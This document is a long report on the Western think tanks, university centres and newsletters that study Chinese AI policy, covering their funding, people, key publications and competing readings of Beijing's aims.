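# Western research on Chinese AI policy: the centres, their competing readings and their influence

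## Chinese AI policy and the people abroad who study it

A small field of Western think tanks, university centres, translators and newsletter writers studies how China develops and governs artificial intelligence. The think tanks produce research meant to inform policy, usually with money from foundations, governments, companies or donors. The field grew up after July 2017, when China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many of its readers are officials in Washington, London and Brussels who weigh which chips Chinese companies may buy, or whether to negotiate with Beijing over the dangers of advanced AI. Few of these officials read Chinese, so their beliefs about China's intentions depend heavily on researchers who disagree with one another.

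### Who makes the policy

China has parallel Communist Party and state hierarchies. The Party holds the real power, but state ministries and agencies write most of the rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mapped the main bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after the American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI.

Xi Jinping and the Politburo set the direction, and Party commissions under senior leaders oversee broad areas such as the internet or science. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans. It is hard to know how closely Xi follows AI rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) argued that Xi had not managed them in detail, since state media had not credited him with directing them and the texts lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions. This argument relies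 partly on a lack of reports of his involvement, and it predates the April 2025 Politburo study session on AI at which Xi spoke.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for companies because it writes and enforces the binding rules on AI. It also serves as the office of a Party commission that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs. Its main job is to control online content, and its first AI rules were meant mainly to stop algorithms from undermining that control. Sheehan writes that over the past two years or so, the CAC and the standards committee under it, TC260, have also turned to other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI.

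The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, had little to do with AI until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and alarmed Chinese leaders about the gap with the United States. They then chose the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology led on AI in 2017, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mostly advised the leadership on the long-term course of science and funded major projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with AI in factories and other businesses, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them.

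The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, does much of that work, and its experts also help the CAC. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies foreign rules and recommends what China might borrow. Scientists sometimes brief top leaders directly. The head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave the briefing at a State Council study session on AI that Premier Li Qiang held in February 2026, according to the government website gov.cn. Companies also influence regulation. Tencent popularised the bland phrase "deep synthesis" as a substitute for "deepfakes", and the regulators put it in the title of their rules.

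### The main documents

- July 2017: the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of world leadership by 2030 and a rough timetable for regulation. Provinces and cities responded with subsidies, research parks and AI strategies of their own.
- December 2021: the CAC and three other bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in a news or shopping feed. Companies had to file certain algorithms in a new government registry, and users gained the right to switch personalised recommendations off.
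- November 2022: rules on "deep synthesis" required labels on synthetic images, audio and video that might mislead the public. The regulators finished them five days before the release of ChatGPT.
- July 2023: the CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, meaning chatbots and image generators. The April draft had demanded that training data and output be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee, and the regulators softened the text after scholars and companies objected.
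- August 2025: the State Council set out the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services, public welfare and government, in the summary of IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Its model was the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, in which AI had been merely the eleventh sub-item, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* recalled.
- March 2026: the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, put AI near the centre of economic policy and called for home-made chips, stronger security assessments and risk management over an AI system's whole life. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found much of the wording already familiar from AI+, apart from a brief and cautious mention of artificial general intelligence.

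*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes this sequence as a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The cycle fits the strict rules of 2021 and 2022 and the retreat of 2023. But it is based on only a few policy shifts, and it does not clearly predict what happens now, because confidence has been high while the economy has stayed weak since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American one in early 2025.

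China still has no general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council said it would prepare a draft, and its 2023 and 2024 plans listed one. The 2025 plan did not, and included only a commitment to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". The law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out this change in a commentary that Geopolitechs (2025) quoted in English. Meanwhile, lawmakers have added AI provisions to existing law. A new Article 20 in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics and security supervision, but it creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

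Official statements became more supportive of an AI law during 2026. In the preface to its plan for the year, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Yet neither the plan's fourteen bills for the year nor its longer list of bills in preparation includes one on AI. The national legislature's programme, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), puts AI near the end of a list of projects that lawmakers may take up if circumstances allow. In July an NDRC spokesman promised faster progress on the AI Law, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

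Three days later the legislature closed a session in which it passed laws on corruption and Antarctica and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no vote on an AI law. Promises to "accelerate" are weak evidence that a law is close, and the justice minister had already made one in March. An official draft, or a place among the bills due for a first reading, would be much stronger evidence.

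### Why outsiders need interpreters

The Chinese texts of both legislative plans for 2026 mention AI. The official English report on them, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), covers road traffic, teachers and childcare but omits AI.

Reading the original solves only part of the problem, because some key words have no single English equivalent. *Anquan* (安全), for example, covers both "safety" and "security". Counts of how often a term appears can also differ. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* set out to examine "all 30". The two figures presumably measure different things, so a bare number from a Chinese document is less informative than it seems,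 but AI has risen sharply up the agenda on either count.

Secrecy also makes Chinese AI policy hard to study. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group across the ministries, but he has not been able to confirm it. He describes parts of his map as informed speculation, and the whole subject calls for similar caution. He adds that the officials most used to meeting foreigners often hold little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to meet them.

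Chinese policy texts also differ greatly in authority, though they can look alike to readers abroad. A Five-Year Plan guides budgets and officials' careers but gives companies no precise duties. A CAC regulation binds companies, and a TC260 standard specifies what they must do to comply. The ethical norms that an expert committee issued in 2021 are guidance. Scholars have published complete draft AI laws, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but these have no official standing. Mistaking a scholar's proposal for government policy leads to a serious misreading of China, but so does ignoring it, because provisions in the final rules often originate in such work.

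Sheehan complained in 2023 that foreign commentators tended either to dismiss Chinese regulations, on the grounds that the Party can ignore its own rules, or to use them as props. Commentators could do either without knowing what the rules required. As an example of the second, he cited Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who warned that America could not let China "write the rules of the road" for AI.

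### Who belongs to the field

In this report, the field consists of people who study Chinese AI policy mainly from open sources and write about it for readers outside China. Intelligence agencies fall outside it because their work is secret. The field studies CAICT and the Tsinghua institutes, though their staff also meet its members at conferences and in Track 2 dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with officials' knowledge). Concordia AI is harder to classify because it is based in Beijing but writes an English newsletter on AI safety in China that foreign specialists use constantly.

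Think tanks form the core of the field. In Washington they include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Brookings and Carnegie. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also American, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, study China because they are concerned about the risks of advanced AI. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin took up AI as part of its wider research on China. There are also university projects such as DigiChina at Stanford, whose collection on the Five-Year Plan drew on a consultant, a law professor, CSET's translation manager and an independent writer, among others.

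They produce raw translations, explainers, data studies of Chinese companies and laboratories, policy recommendations and testimony before legislatures. Most of the think tanks write mainly for officials, but companies, investors and journalists use the same material. The work also appears much faster than it once did. Sheehan recalled that around 2013 Chinese technology policy was largely unexamined in mainstream debate abroad, whereas ten years later translations often came out within days. Geopolitechs published its analysis of the AI+ document on the evening the document was released.

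Quality control is often informal. China IP Law Update, a patent lawyer's blog, corrected its post on the State Council's plan after Changhao Wei, a specialist on the Chinese legislature, noticed that a bill missing from that plan was in the legislature's own plan.

### The terms of the argument, and four views

Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary even in English, and the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean the more modest "general-purpose AI". Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. To build and run these models, a company needs compute, the processing power that comes chiefly from specialised chips. It needs a great deal at once to train a model and a continuing supply to serve millions of users.

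American companies design the leading chips, and the United States and its allies make much of the machinery for producing them, so Washington can influence who gets them. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so.

The following sections cover four views, which can overlap; the same analyst may want both tight chip controls and regular talks with China. Supporters of chip restrictions argue that computing power is China's scarcest AI input, and that the United States and its allies should withhold it to keep their lead in a technology with military uses. Others argue that Beijing cares more about diffusion, the spread of AI through the ordinary economy, than about reaching AGI first, so the "race narrative" common in Washington misdescribes China's aims.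 A group with roots in AI safety believes that enough Chinese scientists and officials share its fear of catastrophic accidents and misuse for the United States and China to manage some of those risks together. Critics of the field say that the foundations, governments and AI companies that fund the research have shaped which questions researchers ask and which answers receive attention.

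## How research centres on Chinese AI grew in the United States

The American part of the field began on a small scale, with translation. After China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, DigiChina, a new project at the Washington think tank New America, translated it into English. DigiChina counts the plan among its first major translations. The project relied on a network of contributors and received early support through a partnership with an AI ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard. Stanford University became its joint host in June 2019.

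DigiChina published its first special report that October, with work by 14 specialists. Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai wrote about Chinese experts who thought the country still depended on foreign technology despite its commercial success. Jordan Schneider asked whether Chinese AI was heading for an "AI winter", a slump after inflated hopes. The report also included interviews with Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his ChinAI newsletter, and Paul Scharre of CNAS.

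Schneider had started his own outlet, ChinaTalk, in 2017. An early New America profile, *Jordan Schneider*, describes him in Beijing, hosting a podcast then called ChinaEconTalk and sending out weekly translations of popular technology articles from the messaging app WeChat.

CNAS began with the military uses of AI. In November 2017, four months after the plan, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) drew on open Chinese-language documents to work out how China's armed forces expected to use AI. In September 2018 the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, gave CNAS a two-year grant for work on AI and international security, including drafting possible international agreements.

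In the second half of 2018, Gregory Allen made four trips to China for diplomatic, military and industry conferences, and met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI laboratories and company executives. He reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) that China's leaders considered AI critical to future military and economic power, and believed their country had largely caught up with the United States in AI research and commercial products. They also saw serious weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.

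Allen also heard Chinese officials worry about an AI arms race while their government pursued military AI and exported armed drones. He did not think this proved them insincere, since countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of China's support at the United Nations for a ban on autonomous weapons, because China defined those weapons so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. Supporters of chip restrictions and advocates of talks with Beijing could both cite the report. Its main weakness is that officials at such conferences know they are speaking to Americans.

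Allen noticed that Chinese agencies routinely translated American think tank reports on AI and often cited them in their own. He urged American policymakers to become equally good at translating and analysing Chinese publications. A month before his report appeared, a funder had made a far larger commitment to such work.

### CSET and its $55 million

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

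Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET had little to do with China. Its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, argues that governments would face growing pressure to act on AI and would need good advice when they did. The page draws on *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report in which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warned that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse. Its case for the grant never mentions China, and the list of CSET's goals refers only to "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities".

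Much of the case depended on Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had worked for years in global health. Open Philanthropy valued his standing among security officials and believed that he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Schneider suggests that CSET exists only because of Matheny. By his account, the funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted convinced them. Toner, his guest, recalled people asking "Like, four people?" when they heard the idea of a whole organisation for emerging technology and security.

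The founding team had more China expertise than might be expected from the funder's reasoning. William Hannas had been the chief analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which studies published material. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing, where she learned Mandarin and studied Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate. Dewey Murdick, who came from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and had earlier worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, led data science.

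Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice on such an uncertain technology, and that attention from a security think tank might provoke premature regulation. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and Murdick took over. That August Open Philanthropy approved another $38.9 million over three years, on top of $8 million in January. CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

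Murdick said the arrangement let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. For work on China, it also paid for things a single author could hardly sustain, such as a translation service, large datasets and people to maintain them. In 2024 the centre published more than 80 analyses and dozens of translations, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Its four most widely read pieces that year included one on Chinese views of AI in war and another on a Huawei AI chip that tested the limits of American export controls.

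A study of Chinese military purchasing is the best example of what the funding makes possible. CSET's staff collected procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards. Toner told ChinaTalk that state-owned companies won the largest contracts, while most awards went to private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. Her team used language models to sort the documents and then checked the results.

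According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Hannas's group has published several reports arguing that China is pursuing AGI aggressively and by more routes than American companies. Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025 (CSET, 2025). She has described most of her colleagues as not "AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is close. She promised more work in 2026 on the American and Chinese technology sectors and on the security of frontier AI.

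CSET's funding appears to be changing. Open Philanthropy was the only donor above $10 million in both the 2024 report and CSET's *Funding Policy*, which does not date the gifts it lists. The 2025 report, which counts only gifts made that year, does not list Open Philanthropy. This does not prove that Open Philanthropy has withdrawn, since it may have paid its last grant earlier, but CSET can no longer count on roughly $15 million a year from one source. The largest donors in the 2025 report, each above $1 million, were Google's charitable arm and an individual, Craig Falls. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums, and Nvidia, whose chip sales to China depend on rules that CSET studies, gave less than $15,000.

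Toner believes that CSET changed how other think tanks work. She pointed to RAND's "huge" effort on emerging technology and security and to CSIS's growing use of translations and data visualisation, all of which she called core to the CSET model. As CSET's head, she has an interest in that account, and cheaper software would have encouraged charts and translations anyway. But RAND has a direct link to CSET through Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022.

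### Chip controls, ChatGPT and a second round of centres

Two events in the autumn of 2022 brought the field new readers. After the United States imposed chip controls in October, officials, companies and investors needed to know what Chinese firms could still buy or make. CSET had already published on AI chips and export controls in 2020. ChatGPT appeared nearly eight weeks after the controls, and many more people began to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

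CSIS, which was founded in 1962 and covers all of foreign policy, benefited from the first event. Allen had gone from CNAS to the Pentagon's AI office and joined CSIS in 2022, where he led its AI work and became one of the best-known interpreters of the chip controls. He directed an AI centre named after Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur and donor. CSIS's China scholars, then led by Jude Blanchette, worked in a separate group and ran a translation project called *Interpret: China*. CSET, by contrast, had combined research on chips and AI with research on Chinese politics from the start.

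RAND is a much larger organisation that began as an adviser to the US Air Force after the Second World War and still gets most of its funding from government contracts. Blanchette moved there in 2024 to direct its new China research centre. RAND studies Chinese industrial policy for AI and the security consequences of AGI. Toner was glad to see it take up the latter, though she finds the concept of AGI "messy and contested". Open Philanthropy has funded part of RAND's work on emerging technology.

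Scharre became CNAS's leading figure on AI. The centre has studied military AI since Kania's report and later took up chips and export controls. Its donors include foundations, companies and governments.

IAPS grew out of the concern about AI risk that spread after ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy, which was supporting it by January 2024, describes its subjects as AI policy and standards, compute governance, and international governance, all of which involve China. IAPS has proposed rewards for whistleblowers who report violations of American export controls, and its researcher Oliver Guest studies Chinese AI safety institutions.

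Its largest known grant is listed in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and makes grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The table below lists known grants from this source to three of the centres.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Length | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 million | 5 years | Open Philanthropy |
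| CSET | January 2021 | $8.0 million | – | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | – | $4.8 million | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | – | $2.9 million | – | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $0.8 million | – | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11.5 million | 2 years | Good Ventures |

The grants add up to about $122 million, and CSET received five-sixths of it. None of them was for China alone. They paid for all of CSET's and IAPS's work and for CNAS's programme on AI policy, so it is impossible to say how much reached people who read Chinese documents. Open Philanthropy filed them all under "potential risks from advanced AI". This suggests that Chinese announcements and American chip rules explain the demand for research better than the funding for it. Much of the field's growth was a by-product of Open Philanthropy's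 worry about AI in general.

Schneider's experience supports this. ChinaTalk's audience was growing, and by the end of 2023 it described itself as the largest English-language podcast on new technology and US-China relations. Yet paid subscriptions did not cover even one full-time job. The China Project, a news site that many China specialists relied on, closed that year for lack of money.

### After DeepSeek

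The release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 made knowledge of Chinese AI companies useful to many people who had ignored them. All the centres responded quickly. CSET's analysts explained the model to officials and the press. In December, after its Politburo forum and a glossary of Chinese terms for AI agents, DigiChina published an assessment of Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download).

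ChinaTalk, the best-known specialist newsletter, became a small think tank in 2025. With money from advertisers, Emergent Ventures, Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others, it hired its first two full-time employees and hoped to have at least five by the middle of the year (ChinaTalk, 2025). Its analysts in 2025 included Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria. Although Chinese AI was constantly in the news that year, *Our Year in Review* said that a lack of funding still kept ChinaTalk from adding staff.

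Carnegie now has the most visible team devoted to Chinese AI alone. Matt Sheehan, whose map of China's AI bureaucracy the previous section used, directs its China AI Initiative with Scott Singer. Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016, worked there as a journalist, and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, according to his *About Matt*. Singer's background is in AI governance and international relations. He has a doctorate from Oxford, where he co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, and he was the lead writer of a report that informed California's frontier AI law, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*. He also convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts.

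The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* sets out three tasks: to analyse China's AI sector using Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data; to bring together American, Chinese and other experts; and to build up the wider community of analysts. The initiative's team page lists ten people, including a senior vice president of Carnegie and a research assistant. Their subjects include regulation, industrial policy, biosecurity and robots, and one of their longer papers is about "embodied AI", the use of AI in machines that act in the physical world. The page does not list the initiative's funders.

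Brookings came to AI through its older research on Chinese politics and foreign policy. Ryan Hass, a former American diplomat, directs its John L. Thornton China Center, which is named after a donor who was president of Goldman Sachs. Brookings' *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025) covers AI alongside purges in the PLA, the Communist Party's annual plenum and China's relations with its traditional partners. Its scholars therefore present AI as one part of the larger US-China relationship they study.

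The centre's best-known AI specialist is Kyle Chan, who previously worked on Chinese industrial policy at RAND. In June 2026 he joined Hass and R. David Edelman on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, to discuss why the two countries had chosen different strategies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published earlier that year, argued that limited resources and Beijing's priorities had led Chinese developers to pursue different goals from American companies.

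### The argument over slowing down

In 2026 a debate about whether to slow AI development gave the researchers another subject. American supporters of a slowdown had to answer the objection that China would carry on, and few people could say with any authority what Chinese experts thought. In September Leicht and Singer wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that AI was advancing faster than most institutions, including governments, could keep up with. Two months later Sheehan and Zhuang described official pushback from Beijing in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They found scepticism about a slowdown, but not outright rejection, among Chinese technologists and policy experts, and compared this with reactions in the United States.

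Other centres also discussed the subject in public. CSET lists television interviews in which Toner discussed calls to slow AI and the competition with China. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about the official talks between the two governments and a proposed channel for warning each other of AI emergencies. So far the debate has led to articles, interviews and events, but not to a new institution the size of CSET, which grew out of the worries of 2019.

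### A field of familiar faces

Researchers move easily between these centres, and some belong to two at once. Corvino came to ChinaTalk through a Tarbell Fellowship, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI, and is now a visiting researcher at Carnegie. Zilan Qian holds posts at both Carnegie and GovAI. Schneider, who wrote for DigiChina's first special report, has been a fellow at CNAS while running ChinaTalk, according to Schneider's *What is ChinaTalk?*. Toner moved from Open Philanthropy to the centre it founded with its money, which Toner now runs. Staff also go into government and return, as Allen and Matheny did.

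These moves spread useful skills. A newcomer can learn to read Chinese policy documents while working at a newsletter and then use that skill at a larger institution. Some of the CSET imitators that Toner lists would not have followed its model without people who had worked there. The centres also compete for readers, which gives them a reason to check one another's work.

But outsiders can overestimate the number of independent opinions. In June 2025 Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published a Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. IAPS, Guest's employer, announced the same paper on its website as *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The announcement clearly credited Carnegie, but an official who saw the finding under both names might still take it for two studies.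 When several American centres agree about China, it is worth checking whether they used different evidence or relied on the same few people.

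## Research centres in Britain and continental Europe

European research on Chinese AI grew out of universities and older China scholarship, with far less money than the $55 million that launched CSET. Oxford produced the best-known early report, and a scholar at Leiden was translating Chinese internet law before most American centres took up the subject. The largest institution, MERICS in Berlin, studies China in general and treats AI as one topic among many.

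### Oxford and "China's AI dream"

Jeffrey Ding wrote the early report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) at GovAI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The report disputed four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan of July 2017, that the central government ran everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety or ethics.

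Planning had begun earlier. AI joined a list of state "megaprojects" in February 2017, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. Ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests. On safety, Ding cited a book by Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations", but added that other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such calls.

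To test the claim that China was winning, he built an "AI Potential Index". A country's score is the simple average of its shares of the world total in four things that AI development needs.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
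| Companies | Number of AI firms; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Some people, including a senior Baidu executive, thought data would decide the contest. Ding calculated that for China to match the United States, data would have to matter over four times as much as each other driver, though the multiple implied by his own figures is a little over five.

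Ding called the index a first cut, and some of the inputs were poor. One source put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion and another at $9.6 billion. Ding used the lower figure, but the higher one would raise China's score only to about 19. A bigger problem is the averaging, which lets a surplus of phone users make up for a shortage of chips. A developer without chips cannot train a model, however much data it has. Ding's text dealt with this better than his index did. He noted that Chinese factories met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand for integrated circuits and that none of its ten top chip companies specialised in the processors best suited to training AI. More than four years before Washington restricted chip sales, he wrote that catching up might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

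Ding also concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate motive for China's AI drive, an idea close to his later theory of diffusion. His evidence included his own translations, and he offered readers the Tencent chapters on request. His newsletter, ChinAI, offers subscribers translations of Chinese articles and commentary as well as official documents, so readers abroad can see that Chinese writers disagree with one another.

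The report's main link to Europe was its publisher's location. Elsa Kania of CNAS and Helen Toner, who later headed CSET, both gave comments on it, and Ding now teaches in Washington.

### The later Oxford groups

GovAI has since left the university and become an independent organisation. Its fellows have included Kayla Blomquist, a former American diplomat in China.

Two newer groups at Oxford now focus on the subject. One is part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme on the risks and regulation of AI. The group plans to compare Chinese and Western policies, look for possible agreements and convene official and unofficial dialogues with Chinese participants. Its *China AI Governance* page states that research into China's AI industry and governance "remains scarce", and that work turning such knowledge into practical solutions is "scarcer still". The first claim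 is hard to reconcile with the amount CSET alone has published. The second is more plausible, because many people can explain a Chinese regulation but far fewer have worked out what a foreign government could usefully propose in response.

Scott Singer, now at Carnegie, founded the other group, the Oxford China Policy Lab, with Blomquist, whose diplomatic work had covered emerging technologies and human rights, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist* page. Although the lab is British, it aims to reduce the global risks from rivalry between the United States and China.

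The Oxford China Policy Lab also gets some of its money from people worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, recommended $252,000 in general support for the lab (Future of Life Institute, *Oxford China Policy Lab*, 2023). That would employ a few researchers for a year or two. A small university programme for policy work paid for at least one of the lab's other projects.

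### MERICS in Berlin

MERICS has more secure funding. Its parent, the private German foundation Stiftung Mercator, has promised it €12 million for 2024 to 2028. According to MERICS's *Transparency* page, its 2024 budget was €3.96 million, of which the foundation supplied 52.6 per cent, down from 66 per cent in 2023. Public money made up much of the difference, including €500,000 a year that the German government promised as part of its 2023 China strategy. Another 56 companies, ministries and other organisations pay for membership and privileged access to the institute's experts, but their fees provide only about 6 per cent of the budget.

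The German parliament's lobby register gives more detail than most think tanks publish. The 2024 figures below come from the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The register lists public grants above €10,000 and gives the amounts as ranges.

| Public funder | 2024 | 2025 | Work that mentions AI or technology |
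|---|---|---|---|
| German Foreign Office | €590,000–600,000 | €460,000–470,000 | None named |
| German research ministry | €190,000–200,000 | €160,000–170,000 | Long-term monitoring of AI, chips, biotechnology and quantum technology |
| European Commission | €360,000–370,000 | €40,000–50,000 | None named |
| British Foreign Office | €160,000–170,000 | €150,000–160,000 | Study of the social effects of China's AI development (2024) |
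| British science ministry | €70,000–80,000 | Not listed | Two-day training course on China's technological capabilities (2024) |

The total fell from about €1.4 million to about €830,000, mostly because the Commission paid much less. The drop may only reflect when a multi-year project received its instalments, but it shows how much a European centre's funding can depend on the timing of one grant.

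The research ministry's logo appears on MERICS's AI tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, which combines a timeline of technical and regulatory events with short notes on recent ones. The notes for August 2025, for example, cite the Chinese business magazine Caijing and explain that DeepSeek had adopted a data format that would help its next model run on Chinese-made chips. Overall, MERICS judges that China is strong in applications and talent but "trails in the fundamentals", because it depends on American chip designs and software frameworks. It adds that Chinese systems may in the long run be good enough for industry, the military and the security services. The second judgement has proved more accurate than the first, because Chinese developers have since produced models that much of the world uses, despite trailing in chips.

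MERICS does this work without being able to visit China, which imposed sanctions on it, ten Europeans and three other institutions on 22 March 2021. China was retaliating for EU sanctions on four Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Its sanctions barred those targeted from travelling to China and restricted their business there, according to CSIS's *We Stand with MERICS*. Four days later, China announced similar sanctions against people and organisations in Britain. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that academics feared a chilling effect on research at a time when MERICS had more than 30 analysts. MERICS rejected the allegations against it and said it would carry on. Directors of other European institutes protested in a joint letter, *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (SWP).

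The European Parliament, whose members were also on the sanctions list, halted official dialogue with China. Beijing lifted the sanctions on sitting members in 2025, after months of meetings, but MERICS was still on the list that May, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

The dispute was not about AI, but it deprived MERICS of evidence that matters in AI research. Gregory Allen and Matt Sheehan could both draw on time spent in China. MERICS analysts can read the same documents but cannot go to Hangzhou and ask an engineer whether the chips work.

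### Leiden and the Dutch ministries

Rogier Creemers, a legal scholar at Leiden University, was translating Chinese internet law well before the 2017 plan. Digital Asia Hub interviewed him that year as the editor of China Copyright and Media, by then an established database of Chinese policy documents. Creemers later co-founded DigiChina, giving the translation project that started much of the American field a partly European origin. DigiChina took over translations from his site, as the labels on its *Rogier Creemers* page show.

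Rogier Creemers's page at Leiden University lists a 2021 report, written with Julia Voo, on what China's role in technical standards means for the Netherlands and Europe, and a DigiChina discussion of China's draft algorithm rules with Toner and the consultant Paul Triolo. From 2019 to 2023, the Dutch Foreign Ministry funded a project he directed on China and global cybersecurity at the LeidenAsiaCentre, a research centre affiliated with the university.

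With money from a private fund, the same centre published *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a guide for European policymakers. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Beijing's approach as "prudent but accommodative", meaning that economic growth comes first and regulators step in as problems appear. They trace China's diplomacy to the same domestic priorities. Chinese leaders want chips and influence over global rules, and they fear isolation. Many Chinese scholars think the West has stigmatised their country and recommend looking for partners in poorer countries. Qiao-Franco and van Beek expect this shift towards poorer countries to continue. They advise Europeans to study those countries' views, and they see openings for business and strategic dialogue with China.

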